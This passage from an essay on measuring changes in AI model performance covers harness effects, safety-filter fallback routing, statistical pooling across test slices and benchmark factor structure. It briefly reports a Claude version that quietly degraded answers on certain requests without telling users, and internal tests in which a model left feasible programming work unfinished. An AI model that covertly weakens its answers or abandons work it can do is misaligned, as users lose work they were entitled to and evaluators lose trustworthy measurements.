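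The evidence that reasoning depended on server load is weaker still. Vanik compared typical signature lengths across the hours of the day and found that the ratio of the highest to the lowest rose from 2.6 to 8.8 once the text was hidden. But the two highest values come from hours with only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning, while most other hours have several hundred. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6 again. Anthropic has denied since 2025 that it lowers quality to cope with demand, and these logs contain little evidence against that.

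InfoQ (2026) notes that users had also objected to Claude Code handing more of its subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that the April report does not discuss this.

### When a different model answers

In the 2025 and 2026 episodes, the right model answered, but under worse conditions. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, a different model sometimes answered under the same name. Filters checked each prompt for dangerous topics in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Code sent flagged prompts to an older model, Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. The API returned a refusal unless the developer had requested Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

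Testers therefore had to choose what to count. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported scores with the fallback on, because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. The company also calculated scores with every refusal counted as a failure, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives both sets of figures. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Its overall Vals Index score fell from 75.14% to 74.92%.

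The 37.6-point difference on GPQA Diamond is the share of all its questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. The index hardly moved because few of the successes it counts came from the fallback. Anyone looking only at the index would have missed that the API was refusing more than a third of the questions on a science test, while the GPQA Diamond score alone might have led them to conclude that the whole model had become much worse. The pattern recurred in September with the next version. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), counting fallbacks as failures lowers the index only from 67.87% to 66.85%, but lowers the SRE Bench score from 22.90% to 10.69%. Fallback models had helped with 195 of that benchmark's 262 tasks.

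Neither GPQA figure measures how much science Fable 5 knows. The higher one includes correct answers from Opus 4.8, and the lower one counts refusals as wrong answers. Dropping the flagged questions doesn't solve the problem, because they differ from the rest. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8. The gap may exist because Opus 4.8 is weaker or because the diverted tasks are harder. To find out, a tester would have to run Opus 4.8 separately on both groups of tasks.

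For its first two days, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that worked without warning users or switching to another model. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), it applied to requests about building advanced language models. Its possible methods included rewriting the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic, removed it on 10 June and later called it a mistake. A hundred probes drawn at random from all traffic would have had about a 3% chance of triggering it, while a short list of questions about training pipelines might have triggered it repeatedly. Even if the probes had triggered it, the evaluator would have seen only weaker answers and could easily have attributed them to the model's ability.

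### One model, two harnesses

The harness alone can move a score further than most model updates do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. In September 2026 the foundation behind it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, at six levels of effort, and published these scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
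|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can still use its earlier work. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. With effort at maximum in both, the harness accounts for a 36-point difference.

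OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the conversation once it grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the conversation instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show a similar effect. Anthropic's March bug also discarded earlier reasoning, so the drop users noticed in long sessions is about what one would expect.

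Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate how much better one model is than another. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a huge gain, but one of about 55 points rather than 92.

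### Comparisons that locate a cause

An evaluator can run the same items through the product and directly through the endpoint, with the same model name and effort. If the product's score has fallen since the last test and the endpoint's has not, the harness is the most likely cause. By Anthropic's account, a well-designed test would have found this pattern in March 2026. If both scores have fallen, the cause is probably in the weights or the servers, and running the items on another company's servers can help to tell which. In August 2025, for example, Sonnet 4 would have done better through Amazon or Google than through Anthropic. The relevant measure is the change in the gap between the two scores. If a product and an endpoint have always differed by five points, perhaps because the product adds its own instructions, that difference is not evidence of a recent decline.

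With old versions, an evaluator can replace the model or the harness one at a time. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists the numbers and dates of Claude Code's releases, and a provider may keep an older model available under a fixed name. Suppose the old model scores 70% in the old harness and 62% in the new one, while the new model scores 71% and 63%. The new harness lowers either model's score by eight points, and the new model scores one point higher than the old one in either harness. An evaluator who tested only the old pair and the new pair would see a seven-point fall and might well blame the model.

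But a system's behavior can change even when its name or version number stays the same. The 2025 bugs affected models whose names had not changed. Providers can also remotely change how installed software behaves. VentureBeat reported Cherny as saying that turning off Claude Code's usage reporting also turns off the controls for some experiments, which can change how long it stores earlier context. So if an old release performs as badly as a new one, the harness could still be the cause.

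An evaluator who suspects particular settings can change one at a time and leave the rest alone. Anthropic found the harm in its length prompt this way, by removing lines from the instructions and rerunning the tests. This works less well when settings interact. In ARC Prize's results, raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the Standard harness but 0.6 in the Provider Adapter harness, so a tester who tried only the Provider Adapter harness would have concluded that effort hardly matters. Three suspect settings, each on or off, give only eight combinations, which are all worth running if the budget allows.

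An evaluator can also run a second model through the same harness on both dates. If the first model's score falls by ten points and the second's by eight, the difference suggests that only two of the ten points are specific to the first model. An open model on the evaluator's own computer makes a good comparison, because nobody else can change its weights or its servers. The estimate is noisier than either fall alone. If each fall has an independent standard error of four points, the difference between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7$ points. The method also assumes that a change in the harness would hurt both models equally, which may be false. Anthropic tunes Claude Code for each new model, so a change that suits one can harm another, though Claude Code's length prompt happened to lower the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by the same 3%.

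A problem that can be fixed by changing a harness setting may still have come from the model. In November 2026 users complained that Claude was leaving tasks unfinished. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* cites internal tests in which the new model Mythos 5.2 left feasible work undone in 6% to 13% of medium and hard programming sessions, compared with 4% for the earlier Fable 5.1. Changes to the instructions and the harness reduced the number of early stops. If both models ran in the same harness, the tendency came at least partly from the new model, even though changes outside the model reduced it.

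## How far should a change on one slice move the estimate for the rest?

An evaluator who knows that a change in the model caused a ten-point fall in physics still doesn't know how far the fall extends. In law and history, which the evaluator hasn't tested, the model may be as good as before or ten points worse. The estimate for those subjects depends on how updates usually affect different subjects. Economists worked out how to calculate such an estimate half a century ago, for a similar problem about prices.

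### One price and all prices

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), imagined producers in many separate markets, each of whom sees the price of her own goods but not the general price level. Suppose a potter finds that her pots sell for 10% more than she expected. She should make more if people want more pots, but not if all prices have risen by 10%, because then she is no better off than before. She can't tell from the price of pots alone which has happened.

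Lucas treated the price in each market as the general price level plus a deviation that belongs to that market, and assumed that the two vary independently. The potter should then attribute to general inflation a fraction

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

of the surprise in her own price, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general price level around what she expected and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the deviations between markets. If the standard deviations are 2% for general prices and 4% for deviations, the fraction is $4/(4+16)$, or a fifth. She should put about 2 points of the 10% rise down to inflation and 8 to the demand for pots.

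The fraction depends on the economy she lives in. Where general prices swing wildly, almost any price surprise is probably inflation, and producers who know this will hardly change their output. Lucas checked this with data from 18 countries for 1951 to 1967. An extra 1% of growth in total spending went with 0.91% more output in the same year in the United States, where prices were stable, but only 0.01% more in Argentina, where they weren't. He conceded that the sample amounted to little more than two data points, since Argentina and Paraguay were volatile and the other sixteen countries were all fairly stable. Economists have also disputed whether mistakes about prices explain booms and slumps at all. The inference doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute, and it applies to anyone who sees one quantity move and wants to know about the others.

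### From prices to slices

Write the observed change on slice $j$ as

$$d_j = g + l_j + e_j,$$

where $g$ is the shared change, $l_j$ is the task-specific change and $e_j$ is measurement error, which covers both prediction noise and data noise. Call the variances of the three parts $G$, $L$ and $E$. The potter's problem is the case of a single slice with $E = 0$, because she knows the price of her own pots exactly.

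Now suppose the evaluator tests $k$ slices and takes the average change, $\bar d$. The shared change is the same in every slice, so averaging leaves it alone, while the variance of the other two parts shrinks to $(L+E)/k$. The evaluator wants to multiply $\bar d$ by some weight $w$ to get an estimate of $g$. The expected squared error of that estimate is

$$G(1-w)^2 + w^2\,\frac{L+E}{k}.$$

A small weight misses too much of the real shared change, and a large one lets in too much of everything else. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise,

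$$\hat g = \bar d \times \frac{G}{G + L/k + E/k}.$$

This assumes that the three parts are independent of each other and from slice to slice, that they average zero over many updates, and that $L$ and $E$ are the same for every slice. Noisier slices should count for less in the average. The derivation uses only variances, so it finds the best multiple of $\bar d$ whatever the shape of the distributions. If the parts are also normally distributed, no other rule has a smaller expected squared error, and the remaining uncertainty about $g$ is normal with variance $G(1-w)$.

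Take standard deviations of 2 points for the shared change, 4 for task-specific changes and 3 for measurement error, so that $G$, $L$ and $E$ are 4, 16 and 9. An error of 3 points is what a paired comparison on about 190 items would give at the flip rates of the earlier 50-item example. A ten-point fall on one slice then implies a shared fall of

$$10 \times \frac{4}{4 + 16 + 9} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

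The evaluator should attribute about 5.5 of the remaining 8.6 points to a task-specific change and 3.1 to measurement error. The 95% interval for the shared change runs from a fall of 5.0 points to a rise of 2.3. The probability that the shared change was a fall is 77%, up from 50% before the test.

If the average fall over five slices is ten points, the weight rises to $4/(4 + 25/5)$, or 0.44, and the implied shared fall is about 4.4 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 7.4. If one slice fell by ten points and the other four didn't move, the average fall is two points and the implied shared fall is 0.9. The unchanged slices belong in the average even though nobody complained about them. If an evaluator tested all five but reported only the one that fell, readers would estimate a shared fall of 1.4 points instead.

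More testing on the same slice can remove only the measurement error. With $E = 0$ and one slice, the weight is one fifth, as in the potter example, so even a perfectly measured ten-point fall in physics implies a shared fall of just 2 points. Raising the weight much above one fifth requires testing more slices.

The estimate of 1.4 points is also the expected fall on any single untested slice, because the expected task-specific change there is zero. But that slice will have its own task-specific change, so the 95% range for its true change is far wider, from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 7. The physics result therefore gives some evidence about the average of the other subjects but almost no evidence about law in particular.

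To estimate the change for the whole target population, the evaluator has to add back the task-specific change, weighted by the share of requests it affects. The physics department whose requests are 70% physics should expect an overall fall of $1.4 + 0.7 \times 5.5$, or about 5.2 points, while a law firm that never asks about physics should expect a fall of 1.4 points.

Assuming an average change of zero makes more sense for an unexplained change at an endpoint than for an announced upgrade. If a developer's updates usually raise scores by one point, a ten-point fall is eleven points below the expected score. The estimated shared change is then $1 - 0.138 \times 11 \approx -0.5$, a fall of only about 0.5 points.

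### Where the variances come from

The weights are only as accurate as the estimates of $G$, $L$ and $E$. $E$ is the easiest to estimate because it is the square of the standard error on a slice. Evaluators can estimate $G$ and $L$ from the results of past updates they tested on the same slices.

Suppose that record covers ten updates and five slices. The variance of the changes across slices within each update estimates $L + E$. The variance of the average change across updates estimates $G + (L+E)/5$. If the first variance is 25, the second is 9, and the evaluator knows that $E$ is 9, then $L$ is $25 - 9 = 16$ and $G$ is $9 - 25/5 = 4$, as in the example.

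The trouble is that each update supplies only one draw of the shared change, however many slices the evaluator tests. With ten updates, the estimate of $G$ has a standard error of about 4.4, which is larger than the estimate. An honest reading of such a record would allow shared changes with a standard deviation anywhere from almost nothing to 3 or 4 points, and the answer depends heavily on which it is:

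| Standard deviation of shared changes | Implied shared fall, ten points on one slice | Implied shared fall, ten points on average over five slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 points | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 points | 3.9 | 7.6 |

Hierarchical Bayesian models are a more systematic way of doing the same thing. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Evaluation data come in layers, with runs inside items, items inside narrow subjects and narrow subjects inside broad ones. A flat analysis estimates each subject separately, whereas a hierarchical one assumes that the subjects' success rates come from a common distribution and estimates its centre and spread together with the rates. A low score on one reasoning benchmark then somewhat lowers the estimate for another.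 Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it falls between treating the slices as unrelated and treating them as identical. The shrinkage estimator for the worst of twenty slices was a simple case of it. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model to stop a task with few questions from adding too much variability to the comparison of two AI models.

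Luettgau and colleagues work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, which suit a shared change better than percentage points do. A shared drop of 0.2 in log-odds lowers a 50% success rate by about five points and a 95% success rate by about one. Measured in points, this shared drop looks like a change specific to the first slice.

Their examples compare models and subjects, but the approach extends easily to successive versions. The extension adds a term for the new version's overall effect, which corresponds to $g$, and a term for how that effect differs between slices, which corresponds to $l_j$. *Knowing When to Stop (2026)* uses a similar approach to test whether stopping an evaluation early changes its results. It matches full and shortened runs item by item in each test setting, then pools the differences in a hierarchical model to estimate one overall effect.

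Using a hierarchical model doesn't add information about $G$, though. The differences between slices in a single update are evidence about $L$, but the update contains only one shared change. The evaluator has to get the spread of shared changes from earlier updates or from a prior, which is an assumption written down before seeing the data.

The prior on how much scores vary between subjects can strongly affect the estimates when there are few answers. The first worked example in *HiBayES* uses a prior that puts the standard deviation of log-odds across subjects at roughly 0.1 or less, which is about 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores differed far more, at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and with some 8,000 answers the data outweighed the prior. With 20 answers per subject, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates most of the way together.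 Luettgau and colleagues reply to the usual complaint about subjective priors that an explicit assumption is at least open to criticism. That is fair, but it only helps if somebody reruns the analysis with a different prior.

They also conclude that two models perform equivalently if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies wholly inside the wider one. An evaluator should not use that rule for this purpose, because a slice of ten items has such a wide interval that it would contain almost any other. The evaluator would therefore conclude "no change" wherever they had tested only a few items.

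### Slices as a sample

All of this treats the tested slices as a random sample of the slices that the evaluator might have tested. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued for this approach in a 1973 critique of experiments on language. A researcher might time people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, then test whether the difference would hold for new readers, but not whether it would hold for new words. If the 20 nouns happened to be easy ones, the researcher would conclude that people read nouns faster, and recruiting more readers would only make the researcher more confident. Clark argued that the words are a sample too, so the error bars should include the variation among them.

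Critics answered that experimenters seldom pick words at random, and that carefully matching words between conditions removes much of the problem. A paired comparison is a very thorough kind of matching, but it can't cancel differences in how the update affected each slice. $L$ measures those differences, so Clark's point still applies to claims about untested slices.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. It analyses about 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 harnesses, and treats the benchmarks, tasks and harnesses as samples. Its measure of reliability has the same form as the weight $G/(G + L/k + E/k)$, with some extra terms. It estimates the share of variation in measured differences between models that comes from differences that would persist on new benchmarks. With a fixed total number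 of tasks, this share rises from about 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark to 0.75 when they are spread over nine.

Their variances suggest much more sharing than the example above. The general differences between models have a standard deviation of 0.78 in log-odds, and the benchmark-specific ones 0.52, so the ratio of $L$ to $G$ is about 0.44 instead of 4. If updates had that ratio and the same total variance, a ten-point fall on one slice would imply a shared fall of 4.8 points instead of 1.4. The figure of 0.52 is uncertain, however, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.80. These are also differences between models, many of them from different companies or generations, which differ in nearly everything. An update to one model may change only a few things, so its $L$ is probably larger relative to its $G$ (the next section covers the evidence on this).

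The sampling assumption is weak because evaluators pick slices that are easy to grade, developers often train for the same public benchmarks, and users report slices where performance fell. Hardy and colleagues warn that a result that generalises to new tasks resembling a benchmark may not hold for real uses of the model.

### When most likely nothing has changed

It is reasonable to assume that everything may have changed a little on the day a developer releases a new version, but not on an ordinary day. Under the normal distribution, shared changes of half a point or a point are routine, whereas a served model more often stays exactly the same and occasionally changes a lot. Replacing the single distribution with a mixture of three possibilities fixes this.

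Suppose an evaluator tests five slices once a week. In 90% of weeks nothing changes, in 8% one slice changes, with each equally likely, and in 2% a shared change moves all five by the same amount. Changes of either kind have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the measurement error is still 3 points. These figures are invented, and a real evaluator would replace them with whatever is known about how often the endpoint has changed before.

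Suppose the evaluator tests only one slice and finds a ten-point fall. Before the test, the chance that this slice had changed was 3.6%, made up of 1.6% for a local change to this slice (a fifth of 8%) and 2% for a shared change. A ten-point fall is about 38 times as likely on a slice that has changed as on one that hasn't, so the odds of a change rise from $0.036/0.964$ to 38 times that, which is a probability of 59%. Local and shared changes would look the same on this slice, so their relative odds stay at 1.6 to 2, and the probability of a shared change rises from 2% to 33%. Only testing other slices can change those relative odds.

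The table gives the results for several possible findings. The remaining probability in each row belongs to no change at all.

| Finding | Local change | Shared change | Estimated shared fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-point fall, one slice tested | 8% | 1% | 0.03 points |
| 10-point fall, one slice tested | 29% | 33% | 2.6 points |
| 10-point fall on one slice, none on the other four | 41% | 1% | 0.02 points |
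| 10-point fall on all five | under 1% | over 99% | 9.5 points |

Under the mixture, a small fall on one slice barely moves the estimate of the shared fall, while a large one moves it much more. A single normal model with the same overall variances would multiply every fall on one slice by 0.07, giving an estimated shared fall of 0.2 points in the first row and 0.7 in the second. The first estimate is too large, since the observed fall is no bigger than the standard error, and the second is too small, since the observed fall is more than three times the standard error.

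In the normal model, the estimate of the shared change depends only on the average across slices, so a ten-point fall on one slice out of five, with the others unchanged, implies the same shared change as a two-point fall on all five. In the mixture, the pattern across slices also matters. The four unchanged slices make a shared change very unlikely, so the fifth slice probably had either a local change or an unlucky test.

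The results depend on how rare changes are. If both kinds of change were ten times rarer, as they might be for someone who tests daily, a ten-point fall on one slice would leave an 88% chance that the slice hadn't changed and about a 7% chance of a shared change. The fall would still be more than three standard errors from zero, with a p-value below 0.001.

### Clusters and unfamiliar updates

Both versions of the statistical model assume that task-specific changes on different slices are unrelated, but real slices fall into related groups. An update that changes how an AI model handles Python will probably affect debugging, data analysis and code review together, so testing five coding slices is closer to measuring one slice five times.

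If the task-specific changes on the five slices have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is $16 \times (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 9.6$, compared with 3.2 if they were independent. The weight drops from 0.44 to 0.26, so a ten-point average fall implies a shared fall of 2.6 points instead of 4.4. An unlimited number of slices from the same family would raise that only to 3.3. Hierarchical models can account for this correlation with an extra layer, as *HiBayES* does when it groups narrow subjects within broad ones. The extra layer captures changes that coding tasks share with each other but not with law tasks, provided that the evaluator has tested some law tasks.

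A harness shared by all five slices causes a similar problem, because a fault in it can lower all five scores and averaging won't remove the error. Hardy and colleagues use a separate term for the interaction between model and harness, which shrinks with more harnesses but not with more benchmarks. If the effects of such faults have a standard deviation of two points and the evaluator uses one harness, the weight on five otherwise independent slices falls from 0.44 to 0.31.

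It is harder to judge an update unlike any before it. Variances estimated from years of broad retraining may be a poor guide to a patch aimed at one kind of request, just as a producer who moved from the United States to Argentina and kept her old habits would have mistaken inflation for demand for her product. Release notes can help. If a developer says an update targets coding, a fall in coding performance is weaker evidence about everything else than the usual variances imply.

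The data can also show that the assumed variances are wrong. In the example with standard deviations of 2, 4 and 3, the average change over five slices should have a standard deviation of 3 points. An average fall of ten points is more than three times that, and a change at least this large in either direction should occur in only about one update in 1,200. More likely, this update was bigger than its predecessors. If shared changes from updates like this one have a standard deviation of 6 points rather than 2, the estimated shared fall is 8.8 points rather than 4.4.

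The spread between slices is a separate check. The same assumptions predict that individual slices will scatter around their average by about five points. If all five slices fell by nine to eleven points, they scattered much less than measurement error alone would normally produce. The evaluator should then look for something the five tests share, starting with the grader and the harness.

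## When a model is updated, do its abilities rise and fall together?

The figures that suggested the largest shared changes came from Hardy and colleagues, who compared different models with each other. Researchers have made many such comparisons and nearly always found that models good at one task are also good at others. But this doesn't show that one model's scores move together when its developer updates it, just as tall adults tend to be heavier than short ones, but gaining weight doesn't make an adult taller. The evidence on updates is newer and much less consistent.

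### One dimension in the benchmark scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability lay behind the pattern. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, looks for a small number of unseen quantities that would account for the correlations between tests. With only one such quantity, the standardised score of model $m$ on test $j$ is

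$$x_{mj} = \lambda_j f_m + u_{mj},$$

where $f_m$ is the model's level on the general factor, $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading (how strongly the test reflects the factor) and $u_{mj}$ is whatever is left over. If the leftovers are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

The first studies to look for common factors behind language models' abilities reached different results. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, plus a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) instead found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such conflicts arise partly because the tests covered too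 few aspects of ability.

More recent data favour a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks, with every loading above 0.76. Two typical benchmarks in that set should therefore have a correlation of about 0.75. The paper treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

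Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports a similar figure from its own collection. The median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and only somewhat lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and benchmarks on a common scale. In outline, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

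$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ controls how steeply scores climb as capability rises. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, although this is partly because they are its ingredients. It has only one number for each model, so it can't represent an update that raises some abilities and lowers others.

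Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains once the general dimension is removed. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, then the next best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component has positive weights on all the leading benchmarks and captures about half the variance. The second is borderline, because it captures only slightly more variance than it would in random data. Models score high on it if they do well at using computers and completing office tasks but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models fill the top five places, hence the name "Claudiness".

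### How scores can correlate without moving together

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI's data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Nearly any test would rank those two the same way. Epoch warns that this tends to raise correlations for benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates.

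An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose many developers start from the same score and each release 24 updates. Every update raises every slice by 2 points on average, but each slice departs from that average by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The departures on different slices are unrelated, so an evaluator who sees physics fall after an update should still expect law to rise by 2 points. Yet if we pool all the versions that all the developers have released, the number of updates behind a version contributes a variance of 208 to its score on any slice, and the accumulated departures contribute 48 on average. The correlation between physics and law is

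$$\frac{208}{208 + 48} \approx 0.81.$$

This is higher than Epoch's median, in a world where a surprise on one slice carries no information about any other. (If the departures are normally distributed, about one update in six will lower physics.)

Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that one ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on improving each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes "Claudiness", its name for the uneven abilities typical of Claude models, as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics.

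Reports on successive models suggest that some gains arrive together. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) looked at three model families and found that improvement on one benchmark generally went with improvement on others of the same type. That finding covers only benchmarks of the same type, and only those the developers chose to report. We would also expect it in either of Epoch's worlds, so telling them apart requires looking at single updates, preferably at tasks the developer was not trying to improve.

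### Inside a gain of two points

Cacioli does this item by item, in a comparison where average scores rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but Llama got worse at physics and Qwen got worse at law. To decide which of the 2,000 items had really changed, Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index, which Jacobson and Truax introduced in clinical psychology in 1991 to judge whether a patient's score had changed by more than measurement error.

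For each item and version he took the share of correct answers in the ten runs, $p$. To estimate how repeatable these shares were, he split the runs into two groups of five many times and checked how well the item scores in one group matched those in the other. This gives a reliability $r$, which is 1 if the groups always agree. The measurement error of one version is then $\mathrm{SD}(p)\sqrt{1-r}$, where $\mathrm{SD}(p)$ is the standard deviation of the shares across items, and the index for an item is

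$$\mathrm{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2 + \mathrm{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}},$$

with SEM standing for the measurement error of each version. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below $-1.96$. For the Llama pair the denominator was 0.085, so an item that went from five right answers in ten to eight would have an index of about 3.5.

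By this standard, 21% of items changed in the Llama update and 28% in the Qwen update. This share, called the churn, includes both gains and losses. Qwen got reliably better on 15.3% of items and reliably worse on 12.7%. Among the reliably changed items, the median shift was 5 answers in 10 for Llama and 9 in 10 for Qwen, so on a typical changed item Qwen went from almost always wrong to almost always right, or the reverse.

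However, the index is too lenient on some items. It uses one error figure for all 2,000 items, and that figure is small because most items give the same result on every run. For either pair, a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if an unchanged model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time.

Cacioli's permutation test doesn't show how much of the churn is noise, because it seems to measure whether gains outnumber losses and has little bearing on whether the losses are real. Cacioli randomly shuffled which set of runs was labeled old and which new, then counted the resulting gains and losses. In 95% of shuffles, Qwen had no more than 299 losses. The real number was 254, so he concedes that chance could have produced it. But swapping the labels only turns an item's gain into a loss, or the reverse,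 and the item still counts as changed. If 560 items changed and each was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the 95% limit would be about 299, which matches the figure he reports.

A cruder but clearer check is to estimate how many large shifts chance alone would produce. This check excludes items that both versions always got right or always got wrong, and assumes that both versions had the same 50% chance of getting each remaining item right, which is the noisiest possible case. About 110 of the 952 remaining Llama items and 75 of the 652 Qwen items would then shift by at least four answers in ten. Based on the shares that Cacioli reports, the actual numbers were about 300 and 470, so most of the large shifts were real, in both directions.

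The direction of change was partly predictable, because accuracy had little room to fall on items that Llama 3 had rarely got right and little room to rise on those it had nearly always got right. Cacioli seems right that this can't explain why physics suffered in one family and law in the other. The two families' changes on individual items were also only weakly correlated (0.11).

With only one run per version at temperature zero, the comparison missed 42% of the Llama items that reliably changed, and a quarter of the apparent flips did not count as reliable.

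The study covers only two small models, and its counts for Llama conflict. The 21% corresponds to 426 items, but elsewhere the paper reports 321 gains and 270 losses, a total of 591. The evidence for real churn is stronger for Qwen.

### Losses that an average conceals

Even a small amount of training can change which items a model gets right without visibly changing its average score. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks with 512 items each. On average, 3.56% of the items went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, a net gain of 0.05 percentage points.

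Some flips like these happen without any change in knowledge, because models guess. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-choice test and makes a new random guess on each of the other questions every time it takes the test. It will score about 70% on each of two runs, but about 7.5% of the items will go from right to wrong and another 7.5% from wrong to right.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract an allowance for guessing before they count an item as lost or gained. If accuracy before and after training is $a_0$ and $a_1$ and there are $k$ choices, the allowance for losses is

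$$\frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1).$$

The first factor is the share of items that the model got right by luck before training, and the second is its overall error rate after training. In the example, their product is 3%, less than half the true figure. The formula treats lucky guesses before training and errors after it as unrelated, but a model will mostly be guessing at the same items both times. So the correction is probably too small, and some of the remaining losses are still due to luck.

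The pattern of change that Harmon and colleagues found is harder to attribute to guessing. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after some stage of training, on 12 benchmarks. Training a raw model to reason step by step brought large gains in mathematics and logic. It caused few losses in most areas, but moderate losses in knowledge and large losses on questions about culture. Further training on code or mathematics rarely improved anything else. Some losses had causes other than lost knowledge. For example, one kind of coding model would answer a question about US presidents and then append code, which made the answer hard to extract.

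The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also matters. In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on a text-classification task at five learning rates. The changes below are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Learning rate | New task | Average of the other tasks | Worst of the other tasks | Earlier right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
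| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97% |
| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 95% |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 90% |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82% |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 33% |

In the fourth row, one of the four other tasks fell by nearly 20 points while the average fell by only 3, so the other three must have risen by about 2.5 points on average. An evaluator who had tested only the worst task would have badly misjudged the rest. In the last row the training damaged the model so much that even the new task got worse. There the other three tasks must have fallen by about 16 points on average, so a large fall on one slice would have been a fair warning. These results come from two training runs at each rate on a small model, but they suggest that abilities fall together when an update breaks something basic, and much less so when the update works as intended.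 (Narrow training can also change a model's conduct broadly, which is a separate matter from its ability.)

### The same job under two prompts

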